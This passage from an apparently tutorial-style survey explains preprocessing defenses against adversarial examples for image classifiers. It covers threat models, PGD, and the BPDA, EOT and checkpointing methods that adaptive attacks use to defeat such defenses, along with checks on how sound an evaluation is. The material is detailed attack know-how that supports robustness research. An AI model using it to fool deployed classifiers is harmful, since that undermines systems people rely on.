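# Combined preprocessing defenses against adversarial perturbations, and how they fare when the attacker knows them

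## Adversarial perturbations and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small perturbation chosen to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph that a standard network correctly labels "king penguin" but labels "chihuahua" after a change too faint to see.

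A preprocessing defense alters the input before the model processes it, to try to destroy the perturbation. A combined defense uses two or more such steps. For example, it might resize the image by a random amount, compress it, and then rebuild it with a generative model. How well a combined defense works depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about it.

The problem is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective way to construct such inputs using a model's gradients. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples".

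### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A classifier f takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers, gives each class a score, and chooses the class with the highest score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a loss L measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to y. It is 0 when y gets a probability of 100% and about 2.3 when y gets 10%. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss over many images, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

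Without some limit the attacker could simply replace the penguin with a dog, so the definition needs a budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from an image x that the classifier gets right. A second image x′ is then an adversarial example if the classifier gets x′ wrong and the distance between the two is at most ε. Two distances dominate the literature. With δ = x′ − x for the perturbation and δ_i for its i-th entry, they are:

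‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²)

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, so it combines the changes over the whole image.

The most common budget is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The attacker can therefore change each colour value by up to 8 of the original levels, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all the values at once, raising some and lowering others.

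Most of the measurements come from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing every value by the full 8/255 allowed under ℓ∞ gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, while a typical ℓ2 budget on the same dataset is 0.5. With that ℓ2 budget, the attacker could change one value by half its range or every value by a little over 2/255. Each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids, so a defense can do well under one and badly under the other. Comparing ℓ2 figures across papers is also difficult because some authors divide by the number of pixels and others by the ℓ2 norm of the image.

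Real attackers have no reason to keep within a norm bound, and some visible perturbations are more practical. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm budgets are "highly limited" as a model of real threats but defend them as a minimum test. They argue that a model that fails within a small ℓp ball will almost certainly fail outside it too, although robustness within the ball does not imply robustness to anything more realistic.

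An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use targeted attacks on ImageNet because an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a network to mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman, which proves very little. But a claim that a defense works should cover untargeted attacks, since they are easier for the attacker.

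### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to look for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a maximisation problem: find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD repeats the following update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x_t), y) ) )

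Here x_t is the image after t steps. The starting point x_0 is either the original image or a random point within the budget. The gradient ∇ₓ L has one entry per colour value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The step size α sets how far each value moves. The projection Π then moves any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value.

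With the same red value of 120, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, the value climbs through 122, 124 and 126 to 128 if the gradient stays positive. The next step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If changes in other values flip the gradient's sign along the way, the value moves back down. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes only a single step of size ε, so it cannot make such corrections.

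Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would be much better than PGD at finding the worst perturbation. They had restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But they tested plain networks, where the gradient is informative, and in other networks it may not be.

Gradient masking occurs when a defense looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack, even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. Croce and Hein give a simple example. When a classifier is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD makes no progress. On one CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions,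 was enough for PGD to make progress again.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed inputs that the defended model gets right, and it can be measured directly. *Robust accuracy* is the share the model gets right under attack. The measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might have found perturbations that the one used missed.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to reduce the guesswork. It runs two self-tuning versions of PGD and two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, it gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. AutoAttack became the default test, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defended models by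 2022. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it can be too weak against defenses with random steps. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) got lower robust accuracy with plain PGD than with AutoAttack once they averaged PGD's gradients over many random draws.

### Preprocessing in front of the model

A preprocessing defense puts one or more functions in front of the classifier. With k steps in sequence, the defended model is

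F(x) = f( g_k( … g_1(x) … ) )

so g_1 sees the raw input and f sees only what g_k hands on. Each step has to satisfy two demands that pull against each other. It must change the image enough to break the perturbation, and it must leave enough of the picture for f to recognise. The accuracy that a defense loses on unperturbed inputs is its *clean cost*. Xie and colleagues, who resize and pad the image at random, measured this on 5,000 ImageNet images that all their networks originally got right. With the random steps in place, accuracy fell from 100% to between 97.3% and 99.3%, depending on the network.

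A large part of preprocessing's appeal is that it takes little effort and computation. Xie and colleagues say their method needs no retraining, adds very little computation and works alongside other defenses. The main alternative, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images. The designer must choose in advance which attack to train against, and generating the attacks makes training much slower. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, call preprocessing "model-agnostic" because the same transformation can sit in front of any classifier, though their transformations did best when the network had also trained on transformed images.

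F is also a function from images to labels, so the definition of an adversarial example applies to it unchanged. A perturbation that fools f may not fool F, because some g_i removes it. This is what a preprocessing defense is meant to do, and it is easy to demonstrate. But someone has to attack F to find out whether it has adversarial examples of its own within the same budget.

### Five kinds of attacker

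Attackers differ in what they know about f and the preprocessing steps before it. The table lists attackers roughly from least to most knowledge.

| Attacker | Knowledge of the classifier f | Knowledge of the preprocessing | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Anything from none to the full weights | Unaware that a defense exists | A standard attack, with no adjustment |
| Black-box, by transfer | No weights; perhaps the training data | No details | Attacks a substitute model and hopes that the result carries over |
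| Black-box, by queries | Only the outputs of the whole system | No details | Sends many inputs and follows the answers |
| Grey-box | Architecture and weights | No details | Runs PGD on f alone |
| White-box | Architecture and weights | Every step, though not necessarily the random draws | Runs PGD on F, through the whole chain |

The ordering is not strict. The term "static" comes from *Adversarial Example Defenses*, by He, Wei and colleagues, where this attacker has complete access to the model but does not know about any defense. Such an attacker performs the same computation as a grey-box one. More knowledge also does not always make an attack stronger. A query attacker knows almost nothing about f but gets every answer from the full system F, including the preprocessing, while a grey-box attacker has all the weights of f but gets no feedback from F.

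Even with white-box access, an attacker can have trouble with preprocessing steps that have no usable gradient or that behave differently on every run. BPDA handles the first kind by substituting the gradient of a similar smooth function, and EOT handles the second by averaging gradients over many random draws. An attack designed for the defense it faces is called an *adaptive attack*.

Authors use different names for these levels of attacker knowledge, including the one in the table's grey-box row, where the attacker runs PGD on the bare classifier and then tests the resulting adversarial examples on the defended model.

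- Guo and colleagues call this setting grey-box. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, uses the word in the same way and credits it to Meng and Chen.
- *Purify++* (2023) also calls the attack grey-box, but adds that it can count as a black-box transfer attack, with f as the substitute model.
- *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) calls it "preprocessor-blind" and treats it as a special case of black-box transfer.
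- Xie and colleagues call it the "vanilla attack".
- Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, call it white-box.

The last usage has caused the most confusion. Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser, a neural network that cleans images before classification, and their entry won the defense track of a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference. Their "white-box" test images came from attacks on the classifier without the denoiser. They acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word for these attacks, but their abstract claims improved robustness to white-box attacks without this qualification.

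Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. They needed no special technique because the denoiser is a neural network with usable gradients. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at a budget of 4/255, which is tighter than any considered in the original paper.

"Grey-box" is used almost as inconsistently. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023), the grey-box attacker knows how the defense works and lacks only a secret key, which is nearly the reverse of what Guo and colleagues mean. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), which re-tests a defense based on image compression, uses the word for several different attackers. One has some of the model weights, and another knows only the architecture and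 is unaware of any preprocessing. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) criticizes the inconsistent use of "black box".

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed what an attacker might have instead of relying on labels such as "white-box" and "black-box": the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, the defense's random values or just their distribution, and query access with a given kind of output. Looking for these details behind any robustness figure is safer than relying on the label.

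### The white-box gap

The *white-box gap* is the robust accuracy that a defense loses, at the same budget, when a black-box or grey-box attacker gives way to a white-box one:

gap = robust accuracy (weaker attacker) − robust accuracy (white-box attacker)

In an invented example, a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test images right. Adding three preprocessing steps reduces this to 910, a drop in clean accuracy of 4 percentage points. When a grey-box attacker runs PGD on the bare classifier at 8/255, the defended model still gets 760 images right, a robust accuracy of 76%. When a white-box attacker runs PGD through all three steps, also at 8/255, it gets only 230 right, or 23%. The white-box gap is 76 − 23 = 53 points. A paper that reported only the grey-box attack would make the defense look strong, even though its numbers were correct.

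Even without preprocessing, a model is normally less accurate when the attacker knows it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transfer attacks and 46% against white-box ones, a gap of 18 points.

A negative gap is a sign that something is wrong with the test. A white-box attacker can always use the black-box attack, so the best white-box attack cannot do worse. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe one such case with thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their white-box attack, at a budget of 0.031. Adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, a gap of −13 points. The white-box attack had been following bad gradients. With a better white-box attack, Athalye, Carlini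 and Wagner reduced accuracy to 30%, and the gap became 37 points. A small gap is therefore good news only if the white-box attack was strong.

### Why evaluators assume a known defense

Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after an 1883 text which held that a cipher should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to adversarial examples, and allow the defender a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers generated afresh on every run qualify, as long as the attacker is assumed to know their distribution. The choice of preprocessing steps is a much worse secret, because a company that has built its product around those steps cannot replace them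 quickly.

Another reason to test a defense against an attacker who knows it is that the defender commits to a system first, and the attacker then has as long as necessary to study it. A test against an attacker unaware of the defense leaves out that study. Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying such an attacker. They report that the researchers who had earlier included one, to show that some defenses failed even then, now regret not making that purpose explicit. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to weaker ones, but the converse does not hold.

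Some researchers question whether white-box attacks should be the main test of a defense. Liao and colleagues argued that these attacks are less likely in practice, which makes defenses against black-box attacks more desirable. *FlowPure* (2025) presents a purification method, in which a generative model rebuilds a clean version of the input. It reports that every purifier it studied, including its own, collapses under fully adaptive white-box attack, and it suggests that the field reconsider white-box tests as the primary benchmark.

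The objection has some merit, because a company that keeps its weights on its own servers withholds useful information from attackers, and a defense that helps in that setting has some value. But the objection concerns how common white-box attackers are and doesn't establish how much protection remains once the details become known. Athalye and Carlini add that, in their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attackers tend to fail against black-box attackers too.

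## How an attack is optimised through preprocessing

A white-box attacker runs PGD on the whole defended model F, so every update needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw image. The chain rule of calculus gives it. With z_0 = x for the raw image and z_j = g_j(z_{j−1}) for the image after step j,

∇ₓ L = J_1ᵀ · J_2ᵀ · … · J_kᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), taken at z = z_k

The matrix J_j holds the derivatives of step j, which measure how fast each output value changes as each input value changes. The computer starts at the right, with the gradient at the classifier's own input, and multiplies leftward to get the gradient at the raw image. This is backpropagation, the same procedure used to train neural networks.

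Preprocessing can interfere with the gradient calculation in three ways: a step may have no useful derivative, its output may vary randomly so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next, or the computation may be so long that the computer runs out of memory. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 defenses that clean the input, from simple filters and JPEG compression to recent diffusion models. Eighteen have random output, two have no usable derivative, and eleven may exhaust the computer's memory.

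Apparent robustness that comes from one of these problems is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the budgets the original papers had chosen. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

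### Steps with no useful derivative

Rounding is the simplest case. Rounding to 3 bits moves each colour value to the nearest of eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1). A tiny change to the input almost never changes the output, so the derivative is zero except at the boundaries between levels, where the output jumps and the derivative doesn't exist. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps together, so the zeros from rounding make the whole gradient zero, and PGD never moves from its starting point.

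Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, is the answer that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed. The attacker picks a smooth function h_j that behaves much like the troublesome step g_j, and then treats the two directions of the calculation differently:

forward: z_j = g_j(z_{j−1}), the real step

backward: the derivatives of h_j at z_{j−1}, in place of J_j

Most preprocessing tries to return an image close to the one it received, so the obvious choice for h is the identity function, h(z) = z. With a single preprocessing step, BPDA then reduces to

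∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), taken at z = g(x)

The attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's gradient on the result, and applies that gradient to the original image. A grey-box attacker computes the gradient on the original image instead, and so gets no information about what the preprocessing does.

BPDA uses the smooth function only on the backward pass and keeps the real preprocessing on the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the smooth function on both passes, which amounts to attacking a different model, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. BPDA tends to need more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are slightly inaccurate.

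The identity function is not always suitable. Thermometer encoding, for instance, does not return an image, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. On a CIFAR-10 model that used the encoding without adversarial training, BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

BPDA can also hide a weakness if the step it replaces already has a useful gradient. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) describes both situations in successive releases of SABRE, a preprocessing defense published at IEEE S&P 2024. The test code in the earlier release applied BPDA with the identity function to a step that was already differentiable, which discarded the useful gradient. Removing BPDA reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 89% to 0% at 8/255. A later release rounded its inputs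 to eight levels, as in the 3-bit example. PGD therefore got a gradient of zero, and the defense appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini turned off the rounding while computing the attack, turned it back on for the final test, and again got 0%.

Lee and Kim found a similar problem with DISCO, which cleans images with a neural network. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA and 0% when the attack used its real gradients. Low accuracy under BPDA is therefore good evidence that a defense is weak, but high accuracy may only mean that the substitute function was a bad match for the defense.

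### Steps with random output

Expectation over transformation (EOT) began as a way to make adversarial examples that still work when photographed. A printed or 3D-printed example has to fool the classifier from many angles and in different light, and perturbations made for one fixed view usually stop working when the view changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore optimised the average result over randomly chosen views. They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images, applying 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, noise and other changes to each. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of trials. They also 3D-printed a toy turtle that the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

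A random preprocessing step poses the same problem, with the defender choosing the transformation in place of the camera. Let r stand for the random values in one run of the defended model F_r. EOT uses the average gradient over m independent draws:

∇ₓ E_r[ L(F_r(x), y) ] = E_r[ ∇ₓ L(F_r(x), y) ] ≈ (1/m) Σ_j ∇ₓ L(F_{r_j}(x), y)

The attacker draws fresh values of r at every PGD step. The number of steps times the number of draws per step gives the total gradient computations, which *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) uses to compare attacks. Lee and Kim used 200 steps with 20 draws each, or 4,000 gradient computations per image.

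Averaging matters because PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the gradient for one colour value averages 1 over the draws, with a standard deviation of 5. If the draws follow a bell curve, a single draw has the right sign about 58% of the time, compared with 84% for the average of 25 draws and 98% for the average of 100. Successive PGD steps also average out some of the error. Gao and colleagues found that plain PGD with enough small steps often succeeds without EOT.

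Stochastic activation pruning, one of the nine defenses from 2018, randomly switches off neurons. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each one, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Accuracy stayed below 10% even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs.

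Averaging the gradient over random draws can still give a poor attack direction. If the gradient favours a brighter pixel on half the draws and a darker one on the rest, the mean is close to zero and helps with neither. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens with diffusion purifiers, and they aim their attack at selected draws instead.

### A linear example

A linear model shows why such rough gradients are good enough. It is a plausible model to use because, according to an early explanation of adversarial examples, neural networks are vulnerable due to their largely linear behaviour.

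Take an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and the score

s(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i, where every weight w_i is +1 or −1

The classifier chooses the right class if the score is high enough. To lower it, the attacker moves each value by ε = 8/255 against the sign of its weight. Leaving aside the few values that hit 0 or 1, the score falls by

n · ε = 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96

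If colour values were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the score would vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 16. Changing each value by 3% of the range moves the score by six times that amount.

With 3-bit rounding in front of the model, the boundaries between levels are 1/7 apart, so a shift of 8/255 moves a value across a boundary only if the value started within 8/255 of it. For evenly spread values, the chance of this is 7 × 8/255, or about 22%. Roughly 675 of the 3,072 values therefore change by a full 1/7, and the rest do not change. The total is 675 × 1/7 ≈ 96, the same as before. It varies with the starting values, with a standard deviation of about 3.

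On average, rounding preserves the attack's full effect. But its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so plain PGD would not change any pixels. BPDA, which treats rounding as the identity function when computing gradients, recovers the weights exactly and finds the full shift.

Random noise does little better. Suppose that the defense adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16/255 to every value, twice the size of the perturbation. The random changes largely cancel when the model adds them up, and the score acquires a spread of only

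√n × 16/255 = 55.4 × 16/255 ≈ 3.5

The perturbation grows with n because all its parts push in the same direction, while the noise grows with √n. The attacker's perturbation of 96 is almost 28 times the spread of the noise.

A defense could also add the noise before rounding. The output averaged over many draws is then almost a straight line, with a slope within 5% of 1 away from the ends of the range. But each draw still has a derivative of zero, so the average of the derivatives is also zero and EOT alone would fail. The attacker has to apply BPDA within each draw and then average. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner combined the two methods in this way against the transformations of Guo and colleagues that were both random and non-differentiable.

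In the linear case, one step is enough because the gradient is the same at every point and in every random draw. In a real network, the gradient varies as the attacker changes the image, and a random resize shifts the image relative to the weights. The attacker then needs many iterations, and errors in the gradient can send the search in the wrong direction.

Rounding and noise also treat each colour value separately, whereas many preprocessing steps mix neighbouring values. A blur, for example, might replace each value with the average of a 3 × 3 block. If the weights have random signs, the original perturbation then shifts the score by only about 11, because neighbouring changes cancel. A perturbation computed through the blur shifts it by about 26, which is still far below 96. The blur therefore weakens the attack here, although it also removes detail that the classifier might need. More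 elaborate steps would have to be measured to know whether they also weaken it.

### Long computations

A generative purifier may run a large network dozens of times before passing an image to the classifier. The identity function is often a poor approximation of this process, so an attacker would prefer the exact gradient. Computing it with ordinary backpropagation takes a lot of memory, because the derivative of each operation depends on its inputs, which must be stored until the backward pass reaches them. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), a 2 GB diffusion model working on 256 × 256 pixel images needs up to 25 GB for only five denoising steps.

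The solution is to throw most of the intermediate results away and compute them again later. Specialists in automatic differentiation already knew this as gradient checkpointing when Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, applied it to deep learning in general. They divide a chain of n steps into k segments. On the way forward, the computer saves only the result at the end of each segment. On the way back, it reruns one segment at a time from the nearest saved result, and keeps the details just long enough to differentiate that segment. The memory needed is roughly

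k + n/k, which is smallest at k = √n, where it equals 2√n

For a chain of 100 steps, the computer stores about 20 results at a time instead of 100. This requires one extra forward pass. A backward pass takes nearly twice as long as a forward one, so the total time rises by about a third. Chen and colleagues reduced the memory for a 1,000-layer network from 48 GB to 7 GB.

The resulting gradient is exact as long as the second run reproduces the first. For a diffusion purifier, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) explain in *DiffBreak* that both runs must call the network at the same points in the denoising schedule, and a small rounding difference can make those points differ. The second run must also reuse any random noise from the first. The code must follow every route by which the input affects the output, including any extra guidance signal that the purifier takes from the original image.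 Kassis and colleagues found that such errors in earlier tests had made diffusion purifiers look more robust than they were.

Before exact gradients became practical, researchers tried other ways to save memory. *ADBM* (2024) traces the sequence for DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, from the adjoint method to a shortened surrogate and then to checkpointing. The adjoint method treats the purification chain as a differential equation and solves a companion equation backwards, using a constant amount of memory. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim tested the method on SODEF, a defense built on differential equations. SODEF kept 57.8% accuracy against an attack with adjoint gradients and 49.3% against one with direct backpropagation. The classifier kept 53.7% without SODEF, so the defense had made it slightly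 worse, which the test with adjoint gradients failed to show.

A long chain can also make the gradient vanish or explode. If each of 100 steps shrinks it by a tenth, it ends up at about 0.003% of its original size. If each enlarges it by a tenth, it ends up almost 14,000 times larger. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack until the entries are as small as the computer's rounding errors, which makes their signs meaningless.

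Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoid differentiating through the long chain when they can find a smooth function h whose outputs the preprocessing g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z and differentiates through h instead of g. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds a loss term that acts on the intermediate images of a diffusion purifier. Kassis and colleagues report that this term weakens the attack, and that the ordinary loss works better once its gradient is correct.

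### Using the tools properly

By 2020 researchers had most of these methods, but new defenses kept failing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks on their defenses. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen using existing techniques, reducing accuracy well below the original claims.

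Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how people tested defenses. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering how their own defense differed. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. They included the preprocessing in the attack wherever possible, looked for the one or two components that the defense depended on, and made sure that a higher loss meant a more successful attack.

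Robustness figures are hard to interpret because even a competent attempt at an adaptive attack may be too weak. However, some kinds of weakness produce detectable signs.

### Checks on the strength of an attack

The easiest check is to run the attack for longer. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reports an ImageNet model that kept 48.7% accuracy after 5 PGD steps, 43.7% after 10, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. Accuracy had levelled off, so more steps of the same attack would have reduced it little further. If accuracy is still falling at the last measurement, that measurement overstates the model's robustness. Evaluators also should not cap the attacker's effort to keep the reported accuracy high. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the defense more robust.

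Another check is to enlarge the budget, which should make accuracy fall steadily and eventually reach zero. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The evaluation of SABRE reported about 93% accuracy at that budget, which is impossible. It also reported that accuracy on a set of speech recordings rose from 84% without an attack to 96% under 20 steps of PGD. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it images from the paper and a checklist for evaluations.

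Comparisons between attacks are also useful. PGD should beat a single gradient step, and a white-box attack should beat a black-box one. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example that PGD missed, something is wrong with PGD. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues also recommend using at least one attack that needs no gradients and testing with individual components of the defense removed. Removing components is especially informative for a combined defense because it can show that a single step is responsible for the masking.

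These checks catch gross failures, and a plot of the loss surface can help explain them. The evaluator chooses one direction d_1 that leads towards an adversarial example and a random direction d_2 at right angles to it, then plots the loss at x + α·d_1 + β·d_2 for many values of α and β. A smooth slope suggests that PGD can follow the gradient to an adversarial example, and a spiky surface suggests that it can't. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss surface of a defense that combines random transformations with several internal classifiers. The surface was extremely spiky but became much smoother when they fixed the random values, which showed that randomness caused most of the spikiness. Averaging over many random draws smoothed it partly. The plot covers only two directions out of thousands,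 so a smooth surface is weaker evidence than a spiky one.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a more direct test. They plant an adversarial example in the model and see whether the attack finds it:

1. For one test image, they sample many points well inside the budget and at least one point exactly at its edge.
2. They run all the points through the defended model and record the output of the second-to-last layer.
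3. They train a new final layer to give one label to the inner points and another to the edge points. If it can't separate them perfectly, they skip the image.
4. They run the original attack on this new two-class model, starting from the test image.

Each edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so an adequate attack should succeed almost every time. Zimmermann and colleagues require a 95% success rate to pass. They also run a random search with a similar number of guesses. If the random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy to tell us much about the attack.

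Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of the eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For one of these two, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, and its code let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example every time, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%.

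Passing the test does not guarantee that an evaluation is sound, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack pushed the model away from its own prediction instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not reveal this flaw because the planted model makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other, random search alone succeeded more than 75% of the time. Failing the test shows that the attack is unreliable, but not whether the defense is robust. The standard version assumes an ordinary linear final layer, so evaluators have to adapt it for other designs. Despite these limits, the test would have caught most of these errors before publication, including some that a reader could not have found without the code. Zhang and colleagues used it on the defense they had plotted, and the original attack passed only 60% of the time.

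Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation ran several attacks in a row and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output rather than from the original image. The perturbations therefore grew to as much as ten times the permitted size, which made the defense look weaker than it was. Stanislav Fort, the defense's designer, found the bug. In the corrected version, the attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate program tests them against the original images and the unmodified defense.

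## Fixed and random input transformations

Early preprocessing defenses mostly used ordinary image operations such as compression, blurring and resizing. A fixed transformation always produces the same output for a given image, while a random one can produce a different output on each run. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) describes the loss of accuracy on clean images as the biggest obstacle to using such transformations in practice.

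### Fixed transformations

Bit-depth reduction is the rounding step from the linear example, and Guo and colleagues used the same setting of 3 bits. Rounding removes most small changes but enlarges the rest. It also causes visible banding, where a smooth sky turns into a few flat stripes.

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, more coarsely for fine patterns because people hardly notice them. At quality 75 out of 100, the setting Guo and colleagues used, common JPEG software rounds brightness to multiples of 8 for the flat pattern and 50 for the finest one. A random perturbation of ±8 levels per pixel changes the strength of each pattern by about 8. Photographs usually have little content in the finest patterns, so rounding removes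 the change there. But an attacker who knows about the compression can put the same ±8 levels into a single pattern, which changes the strength of even the finest one by about 52, enough to survive the rounding. *Shield* (2018), which presents a JPEG-based defense, recommends combining it with other techniques.

A median filter replaces each colour value with the median of the values in its neighbourhood, such as a 3 × 3 block. If all nine values are near 120 and the attacker raises one to 128, the filter still returns about 120, but if the attacker raises all nine by 8, the output also rises by 8. The filter also blurs thin lines and fine texture.

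In *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks*, Liu, DiValentin and colleagues compared 33 transformations that require little computation. They flagged an image as adversarial if the transformation substantially changed the model's output. On CIFAR-10, the median filter was among the four best transformations against two standard attacks, and colour reduction was among the four worst. Guo and colleagues, however, expected median filtering to be a weak defense because an attacker can backpropagate through it. These assessments are compatible because a median filter can disrupt a perturbation made for the classifier alone and still be easy to include in an attack.

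### Random transformations

Adding Gaussian noise leaves the perturbation in place but is meant to mask it. As in the linear example, this takes noise much larger than the perturbation, which lowers accuracy. Gao and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks trained on noisy ImageNet images. These networks classified 67% of noisy images correctly at a standard deviation of 0.25 and 57% at 0.50, whereas a standard ResNet-50 classifies 76% of clean images correctly. A standard deviation of 0.25 is about eight times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

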